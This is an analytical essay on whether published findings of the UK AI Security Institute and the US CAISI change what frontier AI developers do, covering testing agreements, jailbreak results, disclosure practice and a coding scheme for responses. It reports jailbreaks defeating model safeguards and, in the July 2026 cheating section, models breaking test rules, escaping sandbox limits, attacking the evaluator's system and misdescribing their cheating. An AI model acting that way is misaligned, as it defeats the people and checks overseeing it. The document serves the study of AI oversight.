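# Do the Published Findings of Government AI Safety Institutes Change What Frontier AI Developers Do?

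## The institutes, their findings and the question of influence

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak protections, and publish some of the results. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both focus on "frontier" models, the most capable at a given time, and depend on the cooperation of the companies that develop them. Neither institute can order a developer to change or withhold a model, so their findings matter only if the developer chooses to respond or someone with more power makes it respond.

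### The two main institutes

The British institute came first. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its stated mission, set out in AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* (2024), was to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI systems are, a more modest job than making them safe. In the same post, the institute said that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model.

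The US Department of Commerce set up an AI Safety Institute at almost the same time, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and its task was to develop tests, evaluations and guidelines for advanced AI.

Both bodies changed their names in 2025. On 14 February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security". The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory pointed towards military and national-security uses of AI. In June the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and made it the industry's main point of contact in government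 for testing commercial AI systems. By October 2026 the American body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a September executive order had required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center had stopped publishing its evaluations before this change, so its published work carries the older names.

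The two are very different in size. UK AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had roughly 100 staff in May 2026 and £360 million of government money behind it. In October the government promised £120 million more, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget by the reckoning in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). (An eighth implies something like $80 million a year for UK AISI, so the £360 million must cover several years.)

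CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the center still had no permanent director. Two former officials told AP that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. In August members of Congress began asking why the center was no longer publishing its reports on AI systems.

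Other countries, including Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, have built similar bodies. By November 2024, ten institutes belonged to an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members work mostly on shared methods. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice in evaluation, and a year earlier they ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

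### Testing by agreement

An institute can examine a model in depth before its release only if the developer provides access. In August 2024 the US institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), each memorandum set up a framework for access to the company's major new models before and after public release. Testing before release is called pre-deployment evaluation. The institute also planned to work closely with its British partner to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Such feedback is a private report, meaning a finding shared with the developer but not with the public.

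In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it renegotiated the two older ones to fit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as filters that block harmful requests. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none at all so that evaluators can measure what the model can do without those restrictions. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements.

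UK AISI works on the same basis, and a developer can decline to give it access to a model. It evaluated 16 models in its first year, and the companies that cooperated included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that in October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the American government.

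UK AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand a model, order a repair, delay a release or impose a fine. The New York Times reported that its researchers also receive no information about how companies train their top models, so they mostly have to judge a system by its behaviour. In November 2024 the institute expected its position to change, because the government of the day planned to give it a basis in law. But in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham still only asks the companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's expertise. CAISI's agreements are also voluntary.

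Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaching their duties under the Act. These models can perform many different tasks and include those behind the familiar chatbots. By contrast, a developer that does not act on a finding from UK AISI risks, at most, embarrassment and a worse relationship with the British government.

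### What the institutes publish

A finding, for the purpose of asking about influence, is a specific result of an institute's test that a developer could act on. UK AISI's list of publications shows five main kinds:

- Capability measurements show what a model can do. In 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyber-attack simulations from beginning to end.
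- Reports on safeguards show how an attacker could get past them. In February 2026 the institute described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards for a whole range of harmful requests.
- Reports of misbehaviour concern things a model did that nobody had authorised. In September 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach their victims through software the victims rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.
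- Comparisons of open-weight models concern models whose parameters anyone can download. In July 2026 the institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.
- Trend reports put the results of many tests together. The first, in December 2025, showed success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rising from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

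These findings differ in what a developer could do about them. Engineers can try to close a hole in a safeguard. A measurement of hacking ability doesn't identify a fault, so the natural response is to decide who gets access to the model and under what protections. With an open-weight model, a repair may come too late because it doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded. A trend report covers so many systems that no single company has to treat it as addressed to itself.

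UK AISI withholds results that contain sensitive material and shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. The absence of a published finding about a model is therefore weak evidence that the testers found nothing.

### Three claims about influence

To say that the institutes influence developers can mean any of three things:

1. The testing changed something.
2. The private report to the developer changed something.
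3. The publication changed something.

Testing, private reporting and publication may each influence a developer, and each claim of influence needs its own evidence, though people often conflate them. Evidence for the influence of testing is a change in a model, its safeguards or its release that would not have happened without the test. The institute need not have reported anything, because a developer that expects skilled testers to attack its model may well tighten its safeguards beforehand. Evidence for the influence of a private report must show that the developer learned of the problem from the institute and acted on it. Dates help, as does a statement by the developer about what it fixed and why. The influence of publication is harder to establish, since in many cases the developer knew the finding before the public did. It requires an observable act or statement that addresses the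 finding and that the private report alone had not produced. A repair completed before publication cannot be an effect of publication, although the prospect of publication may have hastened it.

Xander Davies leads UK AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. He told The New York Times that his team shares the problems it finds with the companies, which try to fix them and report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. If he is right, this supports the claims about testing and private reports, but not the claim about publication, because everything he describes could happen even if nobody published anything.

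Two terms from the study of cause and effect, "counterfactual" and "confounder", come up whenever someone tries to settle such a claim. Suppose a friend who knows about cars says your tyres are worn, and a week later you buy new ones. Whether the remark caused the purchase depends on the counterfactual, which is what you would have done if your friend had said nothing. If you already had a garage appointment that week, you might have bought the tyres anyway. The appointment is then a confounder, another cause that could have produced the same result and that makes the remark look more effective than it was.

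It is hard to tell how much an institute's findings influence developers, because developers have other reasons to improve their safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google employ their own safety teams, outside researchers regularly find gaps, and fixes made since August 2026 may owe something to the European Commission's power to fine. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. This is decent evidence that safeguards became harder to beat, at least for these testers, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement the companies would have made on their own.

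### Two expectations

British ministers are confident that the institute's findings change what developers do. When the first trend report came out, Narayan described the institute's work as testing leading systems with their developers, finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before the systems are widely used. The accompanying press release went further and presented such repairs as already happening. Some developers are supportive too, and OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing. They all have reasons to speak well of the arrangement, since the minister answers for the institute and a company that favours voluntary testing may prefer it to regulation. Their testimony is still some evidence, because they are the people who see the private reports.

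Critics expect much less because, in their view, an institute can warn of a danger but has no power to act if the warning is ignored. The New York Times noted a widespread fear that UK AISI's work is insufficient, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. The worry in the United States is partly about independence. Some critics who spoke to AP feared that, with the White House so close, officials could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, wondered what role remains for government testing when the largest companies are also being encouraged to build their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators.

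The ministers and the critics are partly arguing about different things. An institute may have influence without legal power, because a company may have its own reasons to fix a flaw that somebody points out, such as not wanting criminals to use its product. But a series of fixed jailbreaks would not answer the critics, who are concerned with findings that call for larger sacrifices. Fixing a jailbreak may take some engineers' time, while postponing a release can cost a company revenue and let competitors get ahead. Developers could well welcome the findings that are easy to act on and ignore the others, in which case the ministers and the critics would each be right about different findings.

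## How a finding reaches the developer and the public

A finding about an unreleased model usually reaches the public in six steps. The developer gives an institute access, the institute tests the model, and it reports its findings privately to the developer. The developer then comments on the findings or makes repairs, and releases the model with a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Finally, the institute publishes its own findings. The path is shorter for a model already on the market, because the institute can test it through the same interface customers use.

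### Who controls each step

The developer chooses which model to hand over, in what version and for how long. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, questioned this arrangement. It also warned, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, that a company could game the tests by training its model on the questions.

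Access can also be too shallow to reveal much. UK AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) suspected that the institute had received only minimal access, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence of that, but he reasonably worried that a tester with shallow access might miss dangerous abilities that users, with far more time, would go on to find. He pointed out that Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off.

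The institute decides what to test and how, within the time the developer allows. For two joint evaluations in late 2024, staff at UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) began with trial runs on a small set of tasks. They checked the results for technical faults that might make the model look weaker than it was, adjusted their prompts and tools, and then ran the full tests. In their technical report on the first evaluation, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that real users would probably get more capability out of the model, and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly, than the institutes had in a limited period.

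The institute also decides what goes into the private report, which can contain far more than the public version. The developer can then repair the flaw, dispute its severity, postpone the release or carry on as planned. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for many of the leading developers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes companies that listen to findings but contest their severity, set the repair timetable themselves and never guarantee that they will act. Developers may take a government institute more seriously than a nonprofit, but the institute has no more power to make them act.

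The developer also controls the release date and the system card. It can include the institute's results in the card, say only that testing took place, or omit any mention of the testing.

The institute controls the last step and can withhold results, delay them or publish them in less detail. In both joint evaluations, UK AISI withheld its findings on biology, and the two institutes gave the jailbreaks neutral labels such as "Known Attack #1" so that readers couldn't copy them. How much say the developer has over the text is less clear. The institutes did not state in either announcement whether the company had read a draft or could ask for changes. A company might have good reasons to ask, such as correcting an error or removing a detail that would help attackers, but it might also want milder wording. Readers of the published text can't tell which of these happened.

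### May 2024: five models without names

UK AISI published its first test results on 20 May 2024, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul. According to its *Our fourth progress report*, the institute ran the tests in April on models that were already public. It called the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and said they came from major labs but did not name them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders could not tell whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

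UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers four areas:

- **Hacking.** The models attempted 83 public challenges written for high-school students, 12 written for university students and 10 that the institute had commissioned itself. In each, the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a file or on a server. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges but got almost nowhere with the university ones.
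- **Chemistry and biology.** The models answered more than 600 unpublished questions. Human experts answered some of the same questions, with web access and up to an hour for each. Most models did about as well as the experts, although Yellow gave incomplete answers more often.
- **Acting alone.** Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of software tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour. No model completed any of the long tasks, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours.
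- **Safeguards.** The institute put harmful questions to four of the models, first plainly and then with a simple jailbreak. When asked plainly, the models mostly refused, although Green answered up to 28% of one set. With a jailbreak, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The jailbreaks also did little harm to the accuracy of the models' answers on harmless questions, so the answers to harmful ones may well have been correct too.

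A developer could most easily act on the last result. UK AISI had given each company detailed findings on its own model so that the company could assess and improve the model's safety. The post includes no reply from any of the companies, and the models' anonymity would make a response very hard to trace. If the company behind Green had tightened its safeguards in June, its engineers would know whether the institute's figures had prompted the work, but an outsider couldn't connect the two without knowing which model Green was.

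Identifying the models only by colour also removed most of the pressure publication might have put on any one company. Customers didn't know which company's model to avoid, and journalists didn't know which developer to ask about the Green model's 28%. If these results changed anything at any company, the private reports are a much more likely cause than the blog post.

### November 2024: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

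Six months later, on 19 November 2024, UK AISI and US AISI published a joint evaluation that named the model they had tested, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the two institutes had published results from parallel tests done before a model's release. Both had shared their findings with Anthropic before the release.

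NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports mostly unalarming results on the model's abilities. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly less than the best older model US AISI tested for comparison. On UK AISI's own set, it solved 36% of the "apprentice" level tasks, against 29% for the best older model. It was somewhat better than its predecessors at improving other AI models, and with biology software it beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

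The results on safeguards were much worse. UK AISI had earlier used a publicly known technique to build a jailbreak against the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It now tried that jailbreak, unaltered, on the October version. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version complied with.

| Set of harmful requests | June version, one attempt | October version, one attempt | October version, best of five |
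|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (public) | 98.7% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| Criminal Activity (private) | 97.1% | 71.8% | 85.3% |

US AISI and UK AISI cautioned in a footnote against reading the fall from 98.7% to 77.8% as a partial repair. A jailbreak tuned to one model tends to work best on that model, so a lower score on the next may mean only that the jailbreak fits it less well. UK AISI also used two other known attacks, which it changed little or not at all, and the October version resisted one better than the June version had and the other worse. US AISI's tests supported the main result. With no jailbreak, 98% of the model's answers to harmful requests got the lowest score for helpfulness, but under each of the four jailbreaks that US AISI tried, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

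Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, released with the model, mentioned the joint testing but gave none of the results and attributed no changes to them. It reported one improvement in safeguards, better resistance to prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). Anthropic said it had built its own test sets of these attacks and trained the models specifically on adversarial interactions. The model correctly refused 89.2% of a set of toxic requests, down from 96.4% for the June version, but it also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. The institutes' announcement four weeks later also reported no response from Anthropic.

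This doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored the findings. It may have made changes that it didn't describe, or decided that its other defences were enough. The institutes noted that a model's built-in safeguards are only one way a company can prevent misuse. Still, when they published, they described jailbreaks that had worked on the version they tested and did not indicate that anyone had blocked them.

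### December 2024: o1

The institutes followed the same procedure with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release on 5 December 2024 and published their report on 18 December. This time the report covered only three areas and left out safeguards.

According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 performed about as well as the models already available. The main exception was cryptography, where it solved three hacking challenges that none of the others had solved. This brought its score on the 40 public challenges to 45%, against 35% for the best older model. On UK AISI's software engineering tasks, o1 scored 50%, against 67% for the best older model.

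These numbers are uncertain. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained in their technical report on o1 that the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public one. It also had trouble using software tools, and a version without that fault might have scored higher. The public documents also give different figures for one result. The online summary says o1 solved 36% of UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with 46% for the best older model, while the technical report gives 46% for both. The 36% may be a copying mistake, because the institutes had published the same figure for Claude a month earlier.

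OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) states that both institutes tested a version of the model and that the evaluations were "not included in this report". The lack of a visible response means less here than it does for Claude, because the institutes had found o1 roughly as capable as other models on the market and had reported no flaw in its safeguards, so OpenAI had little to fix.

### Which came first

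The table below lists these cases with three from 2026. The gap is the time from the model's release to the institute's publication. For undated posts on AISI's list, the table gives the dates of the nearest dated posts on either side. A dash means the date or order is unconfirmed.

| Model | Release | System card | Institute's publication | Gap | First to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five unnamed models | Before the tests of April 2024 | Unknown, as the names are secret | 20 May 2024 | At least 20 days | Release |
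| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days | Release and system card |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days | Release and system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (announced, but withheld from the public) | — | Between 23 March and 20 April 2026 | At most 19 days | Probably the announcement |
| GPT-5.5 | — | — | Between 28 April and 5 May 2026 | — | — |
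| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 (start of a limited release) | — | 28 September 2026 | 25 days | Release |

One passage in the technical report on Claude gives the release date as 10 October, which would make the gap 40 days. This appears to be an error, because the report's introduction gives 22 October and the model's identifier ends in 20241022. The release date for GPT-6 Astra comes from AFP. The Mythos entry is based on the assumption that UK AISI would not have written about the model before Anthropic announced it.

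In the three cases with firm dates for both the model's release and the institute's publication, the institute published 13 to 28 days after the release, too late to affect the decision to release. The private reports on Claude and o1 arrived in time, but the institutes didn't disclose how many days before the release they delivered them. The lead time matters because a company can block a single jailbreak much faster than it can retrain a model.

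The order of events can also make publication look more effective than it is. Suppose an institute tells a developer about a jailbreak on 1 October, the developer blocks it on 15 October, and the institute publishes on 19 November with a note that the jailbreak no longer works. The developer fixed the flaw five weeks before publication, but the public learns of the flaw and the fix on the same day and may assume that publicity prompted the fix.

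### Coordinated disclosure

The software industry has followed the same sequence for decades, under the name coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible, which then has a set time to repair it before the researcher publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave put the traditional waiting period at a few months. They cite as a model the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that has received reports since 1988. When a flaw affects several companies, it arranges repairs and then publishes an advisory, so that no single company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

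The set time is a compromise. Attackers could use the flaw before anyone had repaired it if the researcher published at once, but the company could put off the repair for as long as the flaw stayed secret if the researcher never published. In the joint evaluations of 2024, the institutes also reported privately before publishing, but they announced no deadline for companies to make repairs.

AI models don't fit the software procedure neatly. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has pointed out that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model. Its flaws are therefore harder to pin down than those of ordinary software, though they can be easy to exploit. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but an AI developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave a similar one working. One risk of a fixed deadline is that it may pass before a reliable fix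 exists.

In *From bugs to bypasses*, a post published on 2 September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, proposed a way to adapt the procedure. They started from the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a guide for organisations that want to set up a channel for reports of security flaws. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* reports that they offered principles for bounty programmes and disclosure programmes through which outsiders can report a way past a model's safeguards.

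Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles for disclosure programmes. A developer should define the scope clearly, look for and deal with weaknesses itself before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The two bodies also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They left some of the hardest questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass, how to handle one that works on several companies' models, and how public the programmes should be.

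The proposal adopted private reporting from software security but left the deadline for later. The principles in the magazine's account set no time after which a finding becomes public. They also concern reports from outside researchers, so they don't commit UK AISI to any timetable for its own findings.

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, both companies required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, with no time limit, that barred them from publishing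 without consent. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks let researchers publish once they had agreed the timing with the company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to let researchers publish at least a general account of a flaw after a repair or a waiting period. As researchers, they would benefit from this, but they also have experience with a reporting channel that carried no obligations. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google regards disclosure programmes as the wrong tool for jailbreaks because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this and note that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

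A government institute is in a stronger position than these researchers because it can decide for itself when to publish. If it announced a fixed waiting period, developers would know from the day of the private report when the public would learn of the flaw. A fixed period would also make it easier to see whether publication matters. If a developer left a jailbreak open for two months and blocked it in the last week before the deadline, that would be fairly good evidence that it acted because of the deadline and not just the private report.

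## What counts as a response and where it can be seen

A response is an observable act or statement by a developer that addresses a finding. A polite sentence to a journalist and a rewritten company policy are both responses, though they differ greatly in significance. The definition excludes anything a company does that outsiders cannot see, so a count of responses will miss some influence.

### Kinds of response

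The table lists the responses roughly in order of how great a burden they place on the developer. The last entries are silence and reduced access, which are also outcomes.

| Outcome | Where it shows | Why the evidence may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledgement:** the developer says it takes the finding seriously | Press statements, company posts | It costs almost nothing and commits the company to nothing |
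| **Dispute of the method:** the developer argues that the test was unrealistic or overstated the problem | Company posts, system cards | The objection may be right, or may be an excuse for doing nothing |
| **Repair of one flaw** | Release notes, the institute's report, a retest | A slightly different attack may still work |
| **Redesign of a safeguard** | System cards, technical posts | The company may have planned it long before |
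| **Change in training** | The next model's system card | The next model also differs in many other ways |
| **Delay or restriction of a release** | Announcements, terms of access | Releases also slip for commercial and technical reasons |
| **Change in the company's safety framework** | Successive versions of the framework | A new version can loosen commitments, and one finding is rarely its only cause |
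| **Silence** | No mention in any of these places | The developer may have acted without saying so |
| **Reduced access** for the institute's next test | The institute's account of what it could examine | The company may have had security reasons or a tight schedule |

A response that burdens the developer more doesn't necessarily benefit the public more. For example, a redesigned filter that blocks thousands of harmful requests may well do more good than a week's delay. Disputing a finding ranks above acknowledging it because a company has to engage with the details of a test to criticise it, and a good criticism can improve the next test.

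A strong act counts as a response only if it addresses the finding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model in August 2026 because it was concerned that hackers could use it, and that Anthropic had stopped testing its own technology on cybersecurity problems. Both decisions would rank high in the table. But Anthropic announced its decision after disclosing breaches by its own models, and OpenAI's stated concern could have come from its own tests. Neither decision should be counted as a response to an institute without evidence linking it to an institute's finding.

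An institute's access to a company's models can also grow. In July 2026 UK AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of an analysis of models' written reasoning because OpenAI had not given it full access to that reasoning, but it included the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Such details are often the only public sign of how the relationship between an institute and a company is changing.

### Where to look

Most of the evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic lists its main publications on its Transparency Hub page. It publishes a system card, or an addendum to an earlier one, with each new model family. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of its systems and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. Anyone looking for a response to a finding from late July should therefore have at least one new Risk Report to read by late January.

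A system card describes a model as it stood at release, so a reader can't easily tell what the company changed in the preceding weeks or who prompted the change. If the company later amends the card, a change log gives the date. Release notes, the short lists of changes that accompany an update, also have exact dates, but a phrase such as "safety improvements" could refer to almost any change. Companies say more about their motives in their own posts, although they choose which motives to mention.

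In safety frameworks, developers set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. A reader can compare two versions line by line and date each change to the period between them. Anthropic has two frameworks. It introduced the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, in September 2023 and updated it in February 2026. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, explains how the company meets SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Documents required by law carry more weight because a false statement in one can have legal consequences. But they follow the law's categories, so a finding that fits none of them may never appear.

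Testimony is useful mainly when a legislator asks about a particular finding. In 2023, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that they were committed to preventing AI from escaping human control, a promise too general to connect to any one test.

A retest, which repeats the same test after the response, is the best evidence that a problem has gone and the only evidence here that doesn't depend on the company's word. But it can't show why the problem went away. A score can improve without anyone repairing anything, as with the old jailbreak tried on the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

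### A coding sheet

A fair comparison requires recording the same facts about each case, and a case here is one finding paired with one developer. If an institute reports the same flaw in models from two companies and only one repairs it, that counts as two cases, one with a repair and one without. Treating the whole report as a single case would hide the fact that one company did not repair the flaw.

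| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Finding and developer | One result the developer could act on, and the models concerned |
| Date of the private report | The day the institute told the developer, or "unknown" |
| Date of publication | The first day the public could read the finding, whether the institute or the developer published it |
| Response and its date | The kind of response, with the date of the act and the date the public learned of it |
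| Stated reason | The developer's own explanation, including whether it credits the institute |
| Retest | Who repeated the test, when, on which model, and the result |

The response needs two dates because a company may repair a flaw months before it mentions the repair.

"Unknown" and "none" have to be separate entries. "None" for the private report means that the institute didn't tell the developer its findings before publishing them, while "unknown" means that no public document shows whether it did. A researcher who reads "unknown" as "none" will credit publication with changes that a private report may have caused.

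The researcher should also set two rules before looking for any responses. The first is how to divide a report into findings, because someone who already knows the outcomes could count a successful case as five findings and an unsuccessful one as a single finding. The second is how long to wait before recording that a developer did not respond. A change in training may not show until the next model comes out, so judging after one month would be unfair to the developer.

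### Findings without a response

Cases in which a developer visibly responded to a finding are easier to collect because they leave documents behind, but they can't show how often findings lead to a response. In a collection of only such cases, the response rate would be 100% whether developers acted on nearly every finding or on one in fifty.

Counting the published findings that got no response solves only part of the problem, because nobody outside the institutes and companies knows how many private reports there are. Suppose an institute has published 20 findings, of which developers visibly responded to 6 (30%), and has also sent 30 unpublished findings privately. The true response rate is 6 in 50 (12%) if developers acted on none of the private findings and 36 in 50 (72%) if they acted on all of them, and the published record would be the same in both cases.

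Published findings may also differ from unpublished ones. An institute can describe a jailbreak more safely once the developer has blocked it, which would make the public record overstate how often developers fix flaws. The record could instead understate this if developers fix most flaws quietly and institutes publish mainly to draw attention to those that remain. The public also cannot tell how many of CAISI's evaluations revealed a flaw that a developer needed to fix.

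### The cheating report of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, about models that broke the rules of its hacking tests without being prompted to cheat. As in the 2024 hacking challenges, a model has to find a hidden piece of text called a "flag", here inside a simulated computer system. Each task has a defined scope and rules, and the institute counted it as cheating when a model went outside the scope or broke the rules to take a shortcut to the goal.

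The institute used another AI model, which it called a monitor, to read the full record of each attempt and label any cheating. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor may still have missed some cases, the rates are lower bounds. They also include failed attempts to cheat.

Each model made 475 attempts. The percentages below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* and match those in Constantin's (2026) *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder also gives the count for GPT-5.4, and the other counts are calculated from the percentages.

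| Model | Developer | Attempts with cheating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | about 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | about 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | about 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | about 37 | 7.8% |

If the attempts are independent, chance alone could move each rate two or three percentage points up or down. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too wide to be due to chance, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily change if the test were repeated.

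The OpenAI models mostly searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems that weren't the target, while the Claude models tended to get around the restrictions of the sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in. In one test, which was set up wrongly by the institute and impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

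Asking the models about their behaviour was not a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often no more useful. Opus 4.7 produced none for 87% of the actions in question, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of cases.

More capable models didn't cheat more often, and the institute concluded that training methods substantially affect the behaviour. Five models from two companies are a small basis for that conclusion, but it is plausible. The most direct response would therefore be to change the training, as the institute said. It warned, though, that training the behaviour away might not be easy, since frontier models had been known to cheat for more than a year. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had described similar cheating by several developers' models in *Recent Frontier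 Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025).

The institute's report doesn't include a reply from either company, and neither do the accounts by The Decoder, Help Net Security (*AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026) and CyberScoop (*AI models keep getting caught cheating*). But press coverage from the days after a report is weak evidence that a company didn't respond. A company that took the finding seriously might say so months later, in the system card of a model it had trained differently.

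A careless researcher could count one Anthropic statement as a response to the cheating report. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said in early August that an incident at UK AISI showed the need for "a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, and that it looked forward to working with the institute to learn more. This acknowledgement came two weeks after the cheating report, but it concerned a separate incident, which AISI discovered on 28 July, a week after publishing the report.

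| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Three models attempted to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs | Two models attempted to cheat in 7.8% and 9.1% of runs |
| Private report | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publication | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Response and its date | None in the institute's report or the three press accounts; later system cards still to check | The same; the August statement concerns another incident |
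| Stated reason | None to record | None to record |
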